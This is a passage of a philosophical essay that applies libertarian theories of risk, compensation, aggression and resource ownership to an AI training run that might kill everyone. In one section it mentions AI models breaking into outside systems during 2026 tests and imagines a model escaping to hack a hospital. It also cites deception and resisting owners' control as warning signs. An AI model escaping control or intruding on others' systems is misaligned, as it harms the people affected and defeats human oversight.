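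Rabinowitz proposed a fairer rule that Nozick had not listed, under which the person who creates a risk pays everyone exposed to it and pays again if harm follows. This is a clear improvement in the neighbours variant, since the neighbours get money now and their heirs get more if the neighbours are killed. In the original run the second payment never comes due, so the fairer rule gives people nothing extra. They also still lack the power to refuse, which they would have under prohibition, because the company would then need to buy permission from each of them at whatever price that person asked.

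### Fried's pool of ordinary risks

Nozick also discusses the legal philosopher Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death. People who drive to work, for example, endanger one another in the same way. Each accepts from others the same risks he would run for himself and in return gains the freedom to pursue his own ends, so no money needs to change hands.

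Nozick thought that explicit payment for each risk would be fairer than Fried's pool, but that working out who had endangered whom, and by how much, would be enormously cumbersome. Even if a central office kept the records and settled accounts every few months, the effort might be far too great for the sums involved. So the pool may be the best arrangement available, although it is unfair to some people, such as a child who is killed by a car and never had the benefit of driving one.

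The example run doesn't fit well in Fried's risk pool. Its risk isn't reciprocal, as the risks of driving mostly are, so the company would draw out vastly more than it put in. People also probably wouldn't take this risk for ends of their own. Some would, perhaps including people with fatal illnesses who hope that the model will find a cure, but Fried's argument requires nearly everyone to be willing. And a pool of this kind makes sense only because it continues. Road accidents kill some people each year while the rest go on enjoying the freedom to drive, but a single accident that killed every member would leave nobody to benefit from the pool.

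A few AI companies might form their own pool, in which each allows the others to take the same risk. That could settle what they owe one another, but it would not mean that anyone else had consented.

The 1 in 1,000,000 variant can more plausibly be called normal, because it exposes each person to about as much danger as three days of traffic in the United States. But the danger accumulates, as Nozick said small risks do. Ten thousand such runs would together carry roughly the same 1 in 100 chance as the original, and Fried's pool has no mechanism for stopping the runs when the total reaches that level.

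### Whether the public would owe the company anything

Forbidding a risky act also burdens people who might never have harmed anyone. Nozick gives the example of an epileptic who is not allowed to drive. He might have driven all his life without an accident, and in a society built around cars the ban makes his life much harder. Nozick holds that the people who gain safety from the ban should compensate him, for instance by paying for taxis. Under his principle of compensation, anyone "disadvantaged" by a ban on acts that only might harm others must receive compensation for the disadvantage.

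If the public had to compensate companies for every dangerous project it stopped, premise 2 of the property argument would survive in a weaker form. The company could not insist on going ahead, but it could demand payment for stopping. Nozick rejects such a duty to compensate in a case very similar to the example run. A manufacturer wants to use a process that is efficient, and harmless if all goes well, but very risky. Nozick asks whether the people who live near the factory must compensate him for the profits he loses when they stop him. He answers "Surely not", any more than they would have to compensate a man whom they stop from playing Russian roulette on them.

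Nozick first tried to explain the difference by pointing out that almost everybody drives, whereas hardly anybody uses a dangerous manufacturing process. But any act looks ordinary if it is described vaguely enough. Playing Russian roulette is having fun, running the dangerous process is earning a living, and an AI company could say that it is only using a computer. Nozick therefore considered the position in which a ban leaves a person. A ban that takes away someone's only way of earning a living leaves him worse off than people normally are, but a ban that takes away only his most profitable option does not.

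By this test the public owes the company nothing for stopping the example run, because the company keeps its cluster and can still earn a living from safer models. But if officials could not tell dangerous runs from safe ones and closed every large data centre, a small firm with no other livelihood might have a fair claim to compensation. Nozick conceded that he had no worked-out theory of disadvantage, so the limits of such claims are unclear.

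An obvious objection to the principle is that people either have a right to forbid the act, in which case they needn't pay, or have no such right, in which case they should leave it alone. Nozick replies that they may have a right to forbid it only on condition that they pay. Even then, they need not pay as much as the forbidden party could have got by bargaining. Someone who pays another person not to endanger him is no better off than if that person had never existed, like a shopkeeper who pays off a protection racket. A company that planned the example run in the hope that frightened governments would pay it to stop would therefore have no claim to the money.

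Rabinowitz also found a difficulty in collecting the money when compensation is due. Everyone who gains from a ban would like others to pay for it, so voluntary contributions may fall short. Nozick doesn't allow anyone to tax the beneficiaries merely because it would be fair for them to pay their share. His theory can therefore require compensation without permitting any way to raise the money.

### Apocalypse insurance

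"Apocalypse insurance" is a proposal to extend to AI the rule of paying people for being exposed to risk. Ordinary liability insurance pays after an accident, which would be useless here, so the company would instead pay every person before endangering them, in exchange for being allowed to take the risk. Supporters argue that a company takes something from others when it keeps the winnings from a gamble and leaves them to bear the losses, and that even a strict libertarian should regard this as a kind of theft. The company would also owe less for a safer run, which would give it a financial reason to reduce the danger.

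Nozick reasoned similarly about pollution. A noisy airport may stay open if its benefits exceed its costs, and the fairest arrangement is for airlines and passengers to compensate the people living under the flight path. The payments serve as a test, because an activity that can't pay for the harm it does is probably not worth having.

A rough calculation gives some idea of the price. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. If the world is worth twenty years of its economic output, or about $2,000 trillion, the expected loss is $7.6 trillion. Spread over 77 yearly instalments, the whole industry would pay about $100 billion a year, or about $12 a year for each person on Earth.

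The forecast predates every current frontier model, so the total should not be taken seriously as a price for today's AI. The valuation is also low, at $250,000 a person compared with the $10 million used above. Still, the method can be applied to the training runs in the example. A 1 in 100 chance would cost $20 trillion, or $2,500 a person. No company could pay that, so the insurance would in effect ban the example run. The 1 in 1,000,000 variant would cost $2 billion, which the largest companies could afford. The scheme is attractive in that it can treat a reckless project differently from a nearly safe one without banning either by name.

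But two billion dollars is only 25 cents a person, and delivering the money might cost more than that. Nozick considered almost the same problem, in which a polluter imposes a cost of twenty cents on every American, so it isn't worth anyone's while to sue. He suggested letting law firms sue on behalf of the whole public and keep whatever nobody claimed.

A company without $20 trillion might offer people a share of future wealth instead. Suppose it had planned to keep a tenth of the enormous wealth its model would create, and now promises to keep only 9%. The 1% it gives up could be worth far more than the premium, but nobody would receive anything before the run, and the people in danger would have only the word of the company endangering them. Still, it would be odd to ignore the benefits completely. If a model had a very small chance of killing everyone and an excellent chance of making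 everyone's life much better, many people might accept the risk without payment, and a premium that counted only the danger could prevent the run.

It is also unclear who would decide the probability. Insurers set premiums from records of past accidents, and no such records exist for human extinction. If the company's engineers put the chance at 1 in 1,000,000 and its critics put it at 1 in 10, premiums based on their estimates would differ by a factor of 100,000. Some supporters would like to use prediction markets, where traders bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities. But traders would have little reason to bet on human extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings.

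Some people would not accept the risk at any price. Someone with very little money might accept a 1 in 100 chance of death in return for a life-changing sum. Someone who already has all the money he wants may gain nothing from the payment, and would lose just as much by dying. Since the example run endangers everyone at once, a single refusal would block it if consent were required. If officials set a standard price instead, the people who refused would have to bear the risk anyway, and the scheme would no longer be a trade.

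Libertarians worry instead about the power this would give officials. Almost anything people do has some effect on others, so an official who may invent a harm and charge for it can suppress whatever he dislikes. Many libertarians therefore want government to punish only a short list of clearly defined injuries, whereas apocalypse insurance would have it charge for something that has not happened and may never happen.

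Supporters reply that they are making a claim about what the company is entitled to do, not offering a finished policy, which they doubt the world could administer. If the company can neither pay people for the risk nor persuade them to accept it, it is imposing the risk on them without permission, and the difficulty of calculating the right price doesn't make it zero. This seems to me a good answer to the company in the original example, which couldn't pay even the low price. It is weaker for the 1 in 1,000,000 variant, where the outcome would depend entirely on the official's estimate.

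The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a way for courts to act without pricing extinction directly. He calls it "foom liability", after a slang word for an AI that improves itself too fast to stop. When an AI caused some lesser harm, a court would multiply the damages for each warning sign that had contributed to it, such as the system deceiving people or resisting its owners' control. Companies would then have a reason to avoid these features long before they became catastrophic. The court would also be judging something that had already happened, which should reassure people who distrust official forecasts. But such punitive damages can only help if a smaller accident comes first, and there is none in the example run.

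### Consent for every risk, or public rules

One way to avoid these calculations is to deny that payment can replace consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nozick returns to stricter rights after chapter 4. In chapter 7, nobody may override an owner's decision about a thing by offering to pay. If people have that kind of right over their own lives, and it covers risks as well as injuries, the company needs the agreement of everyone it endangers. This would fully protect people who would accept no price, but it would also protect someone who objected to the first car on his street, so the threshold problem would return.

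Rabinowitz argues that Nozick could not resolve his question about risk because he treated every risky act as a separate dealing between one person who creates a risk and another who bears it. He also accepted only principles that a lone individual could enforce where no government existed. In ordinary life, everyone both creates risks and bears them, usually from many people at once. Rabinowitz would therefore judge a whole system of public rules by its overall results, such as how much danger it leaves people in, and use democratic procedures to choose who makes and enforces the rules.

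This deals with accumulating risks much better than Nozick's approach does. A legislature could permit a few training runs that each carry a 1 in 1,000,000 risk and then no more, which neither Fried's pool nor a series of private bargains could do. It is also fairer to people who are careful. Rabinowitz points out that people who restrain themselves make everyone safer, including competitors who don't, and that those competitors then gain an advantage. An AI company that cancels a dangerous run may well lose business to one that goes ahead. Without common rules, he adds, the stronger side tends to win disagreements about what is right, and an AI company is much stronger than most of the people it could harm.

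The drawback is that individuals again lose the power to refuse. If a majority voted to allow the example run, a believer in natural rights would ask how it could give away lives that don't belong to it. It is also unclear who would vote, because Rabinowitz writes of rules for the people in an area, and no electorate covers the whole area that the example run endangers. If the company were in the United States, more than nine in ten of the people who might die would have no vote.

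## Rothbard on air pollution and nuclear weapons: whether risk alone is aggression

A reviewer of Nozick's book in Reason magazine asked what anyone may do to stop a man from using a machine on his own land that probably won't blow up, but would destroy the neighbourhood if it did. Nozick thought that others could sometimes stop him, though he couldn't say how great the risk had to be. Murray Rothbard, an American economist who wanted competing private firms to replace the state, thought they had to wait until the man attacked somebody. Rothbard's account of ownership comes closer than Nozick's to what premise 2 of the property argument requires.

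### Aggression as physical invasion

Rothbard set out this account at length in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982). He reasoned that law consists of commands backed by violence, so a theory of law has to say which acts justify violence in response. He argued that only a "concrete and physical" invasion of someone's body or justly held property does, which excludes acts like lying to a friend or missing an appointment.

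Rothbard preferred the idea of invasion to that of harm, which he thought was far too broad. If Bob wins over the woman Jim was about to marry, he hurts Jim badly, and a firm that brings out a better razor blade may ruin the maker of the old kind, but neither has touched anyone else's body or property. In Rothbard's view, owners have a right to the physical integrity of their property but not to its value, because the value depends on what other people choose to pay. An act can also be an invasion without doing any damage, as when someone spits in another person's face.

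Rothbard held people strictly liable for invading another's person or property, so that they must pay damages even if they had taken every reasonable care. His example was an American case of 1896, *Courvoisier v. Raymond*, in which a shopkeeper threatened by a rioting mob shot a man walking towards him who turned out to be a plainclothes policeman coming to help. The appeal court excused the shopkeeper because he had acted as a reasonable man. Rothbard thought he should have paid. His test for such cases was whether the policeman, if he had been quick enough, would have had the right to shoot the shopkeeper in self-defence. Rothbard thought he clearly would, which made the shopkeeper the aggressor, however sincere his mistake.

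### Proof, and the right to go on polluting

Rothbard counted smoke and bad smells as invasions in themselves because they interfere with the neighbours' use of their land. He applied a different rule to things the senses can't detect. Radio waves pass through every house without disturbing anyone, and he saw no reason to stop them. If radio waves were found to cause cancer, the victims could ask a court to stop the transmissions, but they would have to prove the harm.

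Rothbard required victims to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular defendant caused their injury, and he did not accept statistical correlation as proof. For example, many smokers never get lung cancer and many people with lung cancer never smoked, so he thought the correlation could not legally prove that smoking had caused anyone's illness. When several factories independently pollute the same air, he held each liable only for the share of the harm that victims can prove it caused. He conceded that under these rules plaintiffs in pollution cases would usually "accomplish very little", but he thought it far better to let an aggressor go free than to use force against someone who might be innocent.

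Rothbard held that a polluter can even acquire a right to pollute by getting there first. If a company builds an airport surrounded by empty land and other people later build houses nearby, the airport has homesteaded the right to make that much noise, much as Locke's farmer gains a field by planting it. The new residents can complain only if the noise gets louder. An airport built next to existing houses gains no such right. For the same reason, a company could not claim to have homesteaded the danger of the example training run, since the people it endangers were already there.

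Rothbard rejected safety regulation entirely. He thought that if a building collapses on the person who bought it, the builder should pay. But building codes and inspections also burden builders whose buildings stand up and who have invaded nobody's property, so he regarded the codes themselves as invasions. The same objection would apply to a law requiring AI companies to show that a training run is safe before starting it.

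### Why Rothbard refused to count risk

Rothbard let people defend themselves before they are attacked, but only once someone has begun an overt act that threatens an immediate attack. He imagined Smith, who has an abnormal fear of being frowned at and shoots Jones for frowning at him from across the street. Rothbard considered Smith the aggressor. If Jones had pulled out a gun and pointed it at Smith, Smith could have rightfully shot first.

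In a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty*, which Mises Daily reprints as *The Right to Self-Defense*, Rothbard wrote that a threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct" before anyone may answer it with force. He thought people would use any looser standard as an excuse for attacking others. Someone could argue, for example, that a lack of vitamins makes people irritable and therefore more likely to commit crimes, so the government should force everyone to take vitamins.

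Rothbard had already made this charge against Nozick in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State* (1977), where he wrote that once people may use force against others because their activities are risky, "the sky is the limit", and Nozick's minimal state will grow into a maximal one. In the version in *The Ethics of Liberty*, which Mises Daily reprints under the same title, he asks why such a state shouldn't lock up all black teenage boys, on the ground that their group has a high crime rate, and compensate them with good food and playgrounds. It could also ban alcohol and hand out free grape juice. Rothbard expected his readers to find both policies intolerable, and argued that Nozick had no principled way to rule them out. He added that nobody can measure risk except in cases like a lottery or a roulette wheel, where the same kind of random event repeats, so Nozick could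 not solve the problem by setting a cut-off.

These examples are weaker objections than they look, because in each of them somebody must make a further choice before anyone gets hurt. Most of the boys would never commit a crime, and a man who has had a drink must still decide to rob someone. Once the company decides to start the example run, deaths may follow without anyone making a further choice of that kind. A person can therefore reject preventive detention completely and still forbid the run.

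Rothbard's deeper argument is that law cannot reduce risk overall. If people have to wait for an overt act before using force, they are in more danger from real aggressors but less from nervous neighbours who might attack them on suspicion. Roy Childs, another libertarian critic of Nozick whom Rothbard quotes, similarly asked how risky it is to give one agency the power to decide which activities are too risky.

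But law can probably reduce risk as well as move it around. Stopping the example run would remove a 1 in 100 chance of death from everyone alive, including the company's own staff, though it would also create some chance that officials would later misuse their power. Rothbard replied that risk is subjective, so nobody can compare or add up different people's risks. He was much more willing to weigh dangers by their size when he wrote about nuclear weapons.

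### Weapons that cannot be aimed only at the guilty

Rothbard's essay *War, Peace, and the State* (1963) starts from the same ban on aggression. If Smith steals from Jones, Jones may chase Smith but may not fire a machine gun into a crowd to stop him. Jones might say he would rather die than lose his liberty, but Rothbard answered that Jones was really acting on the slogan "Give me liberty or give them death".

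Rothbard argued that an archer or a rifleman can choose to hit only criminals, but nobody can use a nuclear weapon that way, except in the very rare case where everyone in a large area is a criminal. He concluded that using a nuclear weapon, or threatening to, was a crime that nothing could justify. He also wrote that "their very existence must be condemned", and he called nuclear disarmament the highest political good, because mass murder that threatened human survival would be the worst possible crime. In a footnote he mocked conservatives who held that killing millions is no worse than killing one person.

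This is hard to reconcile with his later work. The 1982 article says that simply possessing a weapon can't amount to an assault, and *The Ethics of Liberty* says that the crime lies in using arms to attack or threaten people, not in bearing them. Keeping a bomb locked away is no more an overt act than keeping a rifle.

One way to reconcile them, though it doesn't fit the 1963 essay very well, is to note that the essay is about governments. A government that keeps missiles ready and tells its enemies it will fire them if provoked is doing something like pointing a gun. On this reading, the threat is what makes nuclear weapons criminal, and a private collector who threatens nobody may keep one. But Rothbard condemned the weapons themselves, because nobody could use them without killing innocent people, and this is just as true of a collector's bomb.

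In *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, the economist Walter Block and his co-author Matthew Block (2000) instead turn the point about aiming into a general rule that people may own any weapon whose effects they could confine to aggressors. What people may own therefore depends on how crowded the place is. If a thousand people lived evenly spaced across Jupiter, each could keep an atom bomb in the basement. If the whole world were as crowded as a packed telephone box, even a knife might be too dangerous. On Earth as it is, Block and Block would forbid anyone to own a hydrogen bomb or a doomsday device capable of blowing up the planet. Even an art lover who only wanted to contemplate the hydrogen bomb could own just the empty casing.

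Block and Block noticed that this could prohibit too much. Nobody can confine the damage from an exploding nuclear power station, a crashing aeroplane or a laboratory that experiments with deadly viruses. Block and Block allow all three because none of them is a weapon. If the art lover insists that his bomb isn't a weapon either, his neighbours' view counts for more than his, at least where a reasonable person would agree with them.

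Block and Block also admit they can't say when a bomb begins to exist. If its trigger is a millimetre from the rest of the device, a sneeze might set it off. A trigger kept a mile away is safer, but a determined owner could fetch it in an afternoon. They leave such cases to context and the judgement of a reasonable person, so even their rule needs someone to decide how near a danger has to be.

Fegley and Dominiak (2021), in *Property Rights and Gun Control*, object that only acts can violate rights, and possession is a relation between a person and a thing, not an act. They also imagine a neighbour, Karen, who fears a semi-automatic rifle as much as Block and Block fear a bomb. If neighbours' fears decide the matter, they argue, Karen is entitled to have the rifle banned. Block replied in 2023 that a rifle can be aimed and a bomb can't. He added that people aren't allowed to swing their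 arms if there is "even a danger" of hitting someone's nose.

That last remark treats danger by itself as a wrong, which Rothbard refused to do. In *Reply to Block on Property Rights and Gun Control*, Fegley and Dominiak (2025) answer that Block assumes without proving that possessing the bomb is a threat, and that a weapon threatens people only through what its owner does and intends. Their position is more faithful to Rothbard's overt-act requirement than Block's, but it would allow anyone to keep a hydrogen bomb in the middle of a city, provided he had made no agreement with his neighbours against it and was careful not to threaten them. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to count some dangers as aggression before there is an overt act.

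### Smoke, a bomb, or neither

The danger from the model in the example training run differs from smoke because it crosses no boundary until disaster strikes. Under Rothbard's rules, neighbours could sue over the data centre's exhaust fumes and noise if these reached their land, and they might be able to have the cooling fans silenced. Even if a court treated the danger from the model as a kind of invisible pollution, the neighbours would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it was harming them. They could show only a 1 in 100 chance of harm, so they could not stop the run.

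Rothbard's rules work best in the neighbours variant. The neighbours still couldn't prevent the run, but if it killed them, their heirs could sue without proving carelessness. However, Rothbard rejected vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, and held that only individuals act, never corporations. The heirs could claim against the engineers who started the run and the managers who ordered it, but perhaps not against the company's own funds. A few engineers' savings would cover little of the compensation for several deaths, so even here the threat of a lawsuit might not deter the company much.

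The example training run is like a nuclear weapon in that nobody could confine its worst effects to the guilty. But Rothbard thought nuclear weapons had no rightful use because they kill innocent people when they work as intended, whereas the run would kill nobody if it went as the company intended. Block and Block's rule would therefore treat the run like the virus laboratory and allow it, unless the company is building its model as a weapon.

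That seems the wrong way to sort dangerous things, because knowing that something is called a weapon doesn't help much in judging how likely it is to kill bystanders. If a museum kept a hydrogen bomb so securely that it had only a 1 in a billion chance of going off, Block and Block would still forbid it. Yet they would allow a training run that had a 1 in 100 chance of going wrong and would kill far more people if it did.

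Rothbard's example of a pointed gun is a better comparison. Suppose a man spins the cylinder of a revolver with a hundred chambers and one bullet, holds it to a sleeping stranger's head, and begins to squeeze the trigger. The stranger will probably be fine, and he isn't frightened because he is asleep. Still, anyone who walked in would surely be justified in knocking the gun away, and it is hard to imagine Rothbard objecting. He couldn't say that the risk was impossible to measure, since the odds are known, as they are for a roulette wheel and for the example run.

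The gunman is aiming at somebody, while the company hopes that nobody will be hurt, but Rothbard could not put much weight on this difference in intentions. He took his definition of an overt act from the legal theorist Randy Barnett, who required an act that goes beyond preparation and would "directly tend in some substantial degree" to accomplish the crime. Barnett had also required a specific intent to commit the crime, but Rothbard reported that Barnett later dropped this requirement because what matters is the act. Strict liability also ignores good intentions. Starting the run tends to kill each person on Earth to the same degree as squeezing the trigger tends to kill the stranger. If intent is not required and 1 in 100 is substantial enough for the gunman, it should be substantial enough for the company, and a consistent follower of Rothbard would have to count the example run as aggression.

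But no one knows the odds of disaster in a real training run, so Rothbard's doubts about measuring risk are much more persuasive here. An official who stopped a real run would be in the position of the shopkeeper who shot the policeman. If the run would have been harmless, strict liability makes the official the aggressor, and he must pay. If it would have killed everyone, he was defending himself and others, but he can't prove this because he stopped it. Rothbard accepted a similar gamble for the police. In his system, they may beat a murder suspect for information but must stand trial for assault if the suspect isn't convicted. Under such a rule, a sensible official might not intervene even if he believed the chance of disaster was 1 in 2.

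### When a model breaks into other people's computers

Suppose that during training the model gets onto the internet and breaks into a hospital's computers, as several AI companies' models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. Something has now crossed a boundary, but Rothbard's requirement of physical invasion fits this case awkwardly, because the signals that carry out a break-in are as invisible as radio waves. Rothbard tolerated radio waves because they don't interfere with anyone's use of their property, and a program that ties up the hospital's processors or alters its files plainly does. A program that only read a few files would be harder to classify.

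It also matters who committed the invasion. Rothbard would not make an employer pay for the wrongs of a disobedient employee, since the employee is a separate person who answers for his own acts. If the model counted as something like an employee, the hospital might have nobody to sue. A better comparison comes from a footnote in the 1982 article, where Rothbard holds owners responsible when their dogs or cattle wander onto someone else's land, because the animals are domesticated. He agrees with the traditional rule that a landowner isn't liable for a natural swamp or for native wild animals. A model that a company built and runs on its own machines is much more like a domesticated animal than a natural swamp.

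The break-in therefore gives the hospital a right to defend itself, and Rothbard allowed victims to call on others for help. His writings differ on how much force they may use. The 1982 article allows any force while the crime is going on, whereas *The Ethics of Liberty* condemns a storekeeper for killing a boy who stole bubblegum, because the killing is out of all proportion to the theft. Switching off the company's cluster would probably meet even the stricter standard if nothing milder would keep the model out.

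This produces a strange result if the overt act has to be a visible attack. An hour before the break-in, 8 billion people faced a 1 in 100 chance of death and had no right to interfere. Now they may help to shut the run down because one hospital has lost some computing time. The break-in is alarming because it suggests the company has lost control of its model, but Rothbard's theory treats it only as a trespass. Once the company has disconnected the model and paid the hospital, others lose the right to interfere, even if the company intends to continue training. And a model that was going to kill everyone might not commit a smaller attack first, in which case nobody would gain the right to stop it in time.

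### Warren's "aggressive action"

The philosopher Jared Warren defends Rothbard's side of the dispute in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (2026). Warren considers the reply that a robber who points a gun has not yet hurt anyone, and the gun might be a toy. A victim who fights back is therefore acting on a probability, so Nozick could claim that he and Rothbard differ only about how much risk people must tolerate.

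Warren thinks the difference is one of kind. People can reasonably judge that an armed robber trying to enter a house has begun to cross a boundary. Known robbers who meet for pizza may make a robbery more likely, but they haven't begun one. Warren would therefore rely on the everyday idea of an "aggressive action", which gives the victim a right of self-defence, and would not define it by a probability threshold.

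He also objects that Nozick lets a protection agency forbid methods of enforcing rights merely because it doesn't know whether they are reliable. This is a good objection, and it also applies to AI. If a government could stop any run whose safety it was unsure of, it could stop nearly all of them.

However, Warren admits in a footnote that his idea would "not obviously handle" prohibitions on drunk driving and dangerous science experiments. This is a large gap for an AI company, because the example training run is a dangerous science experiment. The company is also much like a drunk driver, since it is pursuing another goal and doesn't intend to hurt anyone.

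Warren comes closer to the example when he discusses catastrophes. He imagines Professor Evil, who has designed a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button, and notes that believers in natural rights disagree about whether rights give way in such cases. Warren thinks the idea of aggressive action can deal with much of the problem. He says it is permissible to kill a mad scientist to save the world, but not to torture an innocent child because Martian blackmailers demand it. Presumably this is because the scientist, unlike the child, is attacking people.

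It isn't clear whether an AI company that began the example run would be a mad scientist in this sense or merely a careless one. If the scientist's action is aggressive only because he wants to destroy the world, the company has done nothing aggressive. But suppose the run had a 99% chance of killing everyone, and the company went ahead, sincerely hoping to be lucky. Few people would think it had a better claim to be left alone than Professor Evil. So the chance of disaster seems to affect whether an action is aggressive, even when nobody means any harm.

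Warren could accept this without naming a threshold, just as people can call a man tall without settling on a height. But he would then face Nozick's question of whether 1 in 100 is enough. Warren's distinction still narrows the question. Buying chips, hiring engineers and publishing research may make a catastrophe more likely, but like the robbers' pizza they don't begin one, so on his view nobody may forcibly prevent them. But by starting the run, the company would be doing the thing that might kill everyone. If the chance of that is 1 in 100, it seems fair to call the act aggressive. At 1 in 1,000,000 the word gives much less guidance, since ordinary driving also carries a small risk of killing people and nobody thinks of it as an attack.

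## Common ownership of natural resources and the public's claim on AI's inputs

A computer chip contains silicon and copper that nobody made. Premise 1 of the property argument assumes that whoever dug them up became their rightful owner and could pass that ownership on through sales, ending with the AI company that bought the finished chip. Left-libertarians accept this only under certain conditions. They agree with Nozick and Rothbard that people own their bodies and labour, but hold that the natural world belongs to everyone in some egalitarian way. If they are right, the public may have a claim on the company's cluster even if nothing dangerous ever runs on it. That claim would not necessarily let anyone stop the example training run.

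### How much of the natural world one person may claim

Left-libertarians usually start from the Lockean proviso, Locke's condition that people who take something unowned must leave enough and as good for others, but they disagree about what it demands. Suppose the bare land of an island would rent for $90,000 a year. Ann claims two thirds of the land and Ben claims one third, leaving none for Cara, who arrives last.

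Rothbard recognised no such condition, so on his view Ann and Ben owe Cara nothing. Nozick required only that she end up no worse off than if the land had stayed unowned. If she could have gathered $5,000 worth of fruit a year from open land, $5,000 a year would be enough. Vallentyne (2012), in *Left-Libertarianism*, objects that this sets the payment too low. Nobody created the land, and he sees no reason why the people who happened to claim it first should keep all the remaining benefit.

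Under the equal-share version, which Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, defends, owners pay the value of the natural resources they hold into a global fund, and everyone draws an equal portion. If V is the total value, N the number of people and r the value one person holds, that person owes

r − V/N

and receives money if the result is negative. On the island the equal portion is $30,000. Ann owes $30,000, Ben owes nothing, and Cara receives $30,000.

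Michael Otsuka argues in *Self‐Ownership and Equality* (2003) that the proviso should instead give people equal opportunity for welfare. Let sᵢ be person i's share of resources, eᵢ that person's unchosen advantages, such as health, and W(eᵢ, sᵢ) how good a life they make possible together. The shares must add up to V, and W must be the same for everyone. If Cara can't walk and needs $30,000 a year more than Ann or Ben to have equally good prospects, the fair shares are $20,000 each for Ann and Ben and $50,000 for Cara.

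Vallentyne favours the same goal and would let people take more than their share if they pay the full market value of the excess to those left with less. Cara would then receive $40,000 from Ann and $10,000 from Ben. By contrast, Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka, in *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, describe a version close to Otsuka's that caps each person's claim at what is compatible with equally good opportunities for everyone.

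The philosopher Jan Narveson rejects all of this, arguing that people's freedom to use the earth doesn't entitle each of them to some of it. In Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013), Vallentyne disagrees but concedes that equal liberty doesn't decide the issue, because it is compatible with both the egalitarian theories and their rivals. Left-libertarians therefore need a separate argument for equality, and company leaders who share Narveson's view will not feel bound by left-libertarian formulas.

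### Joint ownership and Cohen's objection

Opponents of the example run might prefer joint ownership, a more radical version of common ownership. Its strictest form forbids anyone from using any natural resource without everyone's consent, so any one of 8 billion people could stop the company by refusing.

G. A. Cohen imagined two people, Able and Infirm, who each own themselves and jointly own everything else. Only Able can grow food, but Able may not plant a seed unless Infirm agrees, so Infirm can hold out for half the crop. Joint ownership thus seems to produce equality without violating anyone's self-ownership.

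Under joint ownership, Able's self-ownership is worth very little to him, because everything he might do takes up space that he needs permission to use. Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World Ownership, and Equality*, provisionally concluded that joint ownership of the world either determines the whole outcome, "rendering other provisions merely official", or has no practical effect itself.

Cohen then turned the objection against Nozick. A worker who owns only himself and must accept a capitalist's terms or starve also needs another person's permission to stay alive, yet Nozick counts him as a full self-owner. Cohen argued that Nozick therefore can't reject joint ownership for making self-ownership empty, since capitalism can do the same.

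One reply is that the comparison works only in a world of two people. As the population grows, the worker can look for other employers or start a business, whereas under joint ownership each new person is another owner who can refuse consent. With 8 billion owners, nobody could get the consent needed to lawfully do even everyday things like cooking.

Otsuka accepts that self-ownership can be worth little to people without resources. According to BIEN, a network that promotes basic income, he calls self-ownership "robust" when people also have enough resources that necessity never forces them to sacrifice life, limb or labour in helping others. The starving worker would get land or money of his own, but no veto over how others use theirs. Vallentyne rejects joint ownership because getting everyone's permission to use resources is nearly always impossible, or at least very expensive, and he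 thinks it unnecessary as long as people take no more than their fair share.

Cohen doubted, though, that equal shares would last if people could trade them freely. According to Miller's 1996 review in the London Review of Books, he expected large inequalities to return quickly, probably with capitalists and employees again within a generation. To prevent this, Otsuka would let people hold resources for life but not leave them to their heirs. A hostile critic in the Mises Review replies that this gives people only feeble self-ownership, because even the improvements they make to their property revert to others when they die.

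### Minerals, land, water, energy and labour

Vallentyne defines a natural resource as something that has no moral standing (a rock, for example, but not a sentient animal) and that no agent has transformed. Copper ore in the ground is a natural resource, while a copper wire is only partly made of one. Steiner argues that the title to a made thing can be no better than the titles to what went into it, just as Elizabeth's title to the English throne depends on William the Conqueror's. An AI company that paid an honest price for its chips might therefore still face a claim if the mining company never paid for the ore.

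The size of the public's claim depends on how left-libertarians value natural resources. Vallentyne and colleagues report a disagreement about whether people should share only the value of unimproved resources or also the value of opportunities to improve them. The second approach could give the public a much larger share of AI wealth, because sand is cheap but the opportunity to turn it into chips may be worth a great deal.

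The public's claim to natural resources would cover the site of a data centre but not the building, the road or the power line. It also wouldn't cover the part of the site's price that reflects the nearby power line. River water is natural, but a town's treated and piped water includes the work of engineers. Sunlight, wind and unmined coal are natural, but electricity from a power station is a product, so an AI company's whole electricity bill is a poor measure of what it owes the public for energy.

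These debts could grow after the company had paid them. Vallentyne treats the proviso as a continuing condition of ownership, which people can satisfy one year and fail the next if resources become more valuable or the population grows. If demand for AI doubled the value of unimproved land beside a cheap source of power, the land's owner would owe more.

Engineers' labour isn't a natural resource. They own it and sell it to the company, so other people have no claim to a share. Steiner makes one odd exception for the genetic information that parents pass to their children. He counts it as natural because no person made it, and would tax parents on its value. But a brilliant engineer's parents, not the company, would owe this tax.

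### What the authors of training data might claim

Politicians mention text more than any other input, but it fits the theory worst because people wrote it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on earlier research that found that shared bodies of knowledge are "constructed rather than naturally bounded", and that the people who share them often produce them by sharing. Wikipedia, for instance, exists because volunteers wrote it.

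A company also can't easily violate the Lockean proviso by copying text. Burning a tonne of coal uses it up, but everyone else can still read a novel after a company trains a model on it. The novelist may lose sales to the model's imitations. That is a real complaint, but it concerns competition and her rights as an author, not whether the company took too much of the natural world.

Her better argument starts from labour. Steiner holds that people are entitled to the fruits of their work unless they have contracted them away, so on his theory she could argue that the company needs her permission or owes her a fee. This claim would distribute money differently from a claim to natural resources. A woman who wrote ten textbooks, a man who posted one restaurant review and a newborn would all have the same claim to the value of unmined copper. Under the labour argument, the woman could reasonably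 ask for more than the man, and the newborn could ask for nothing.

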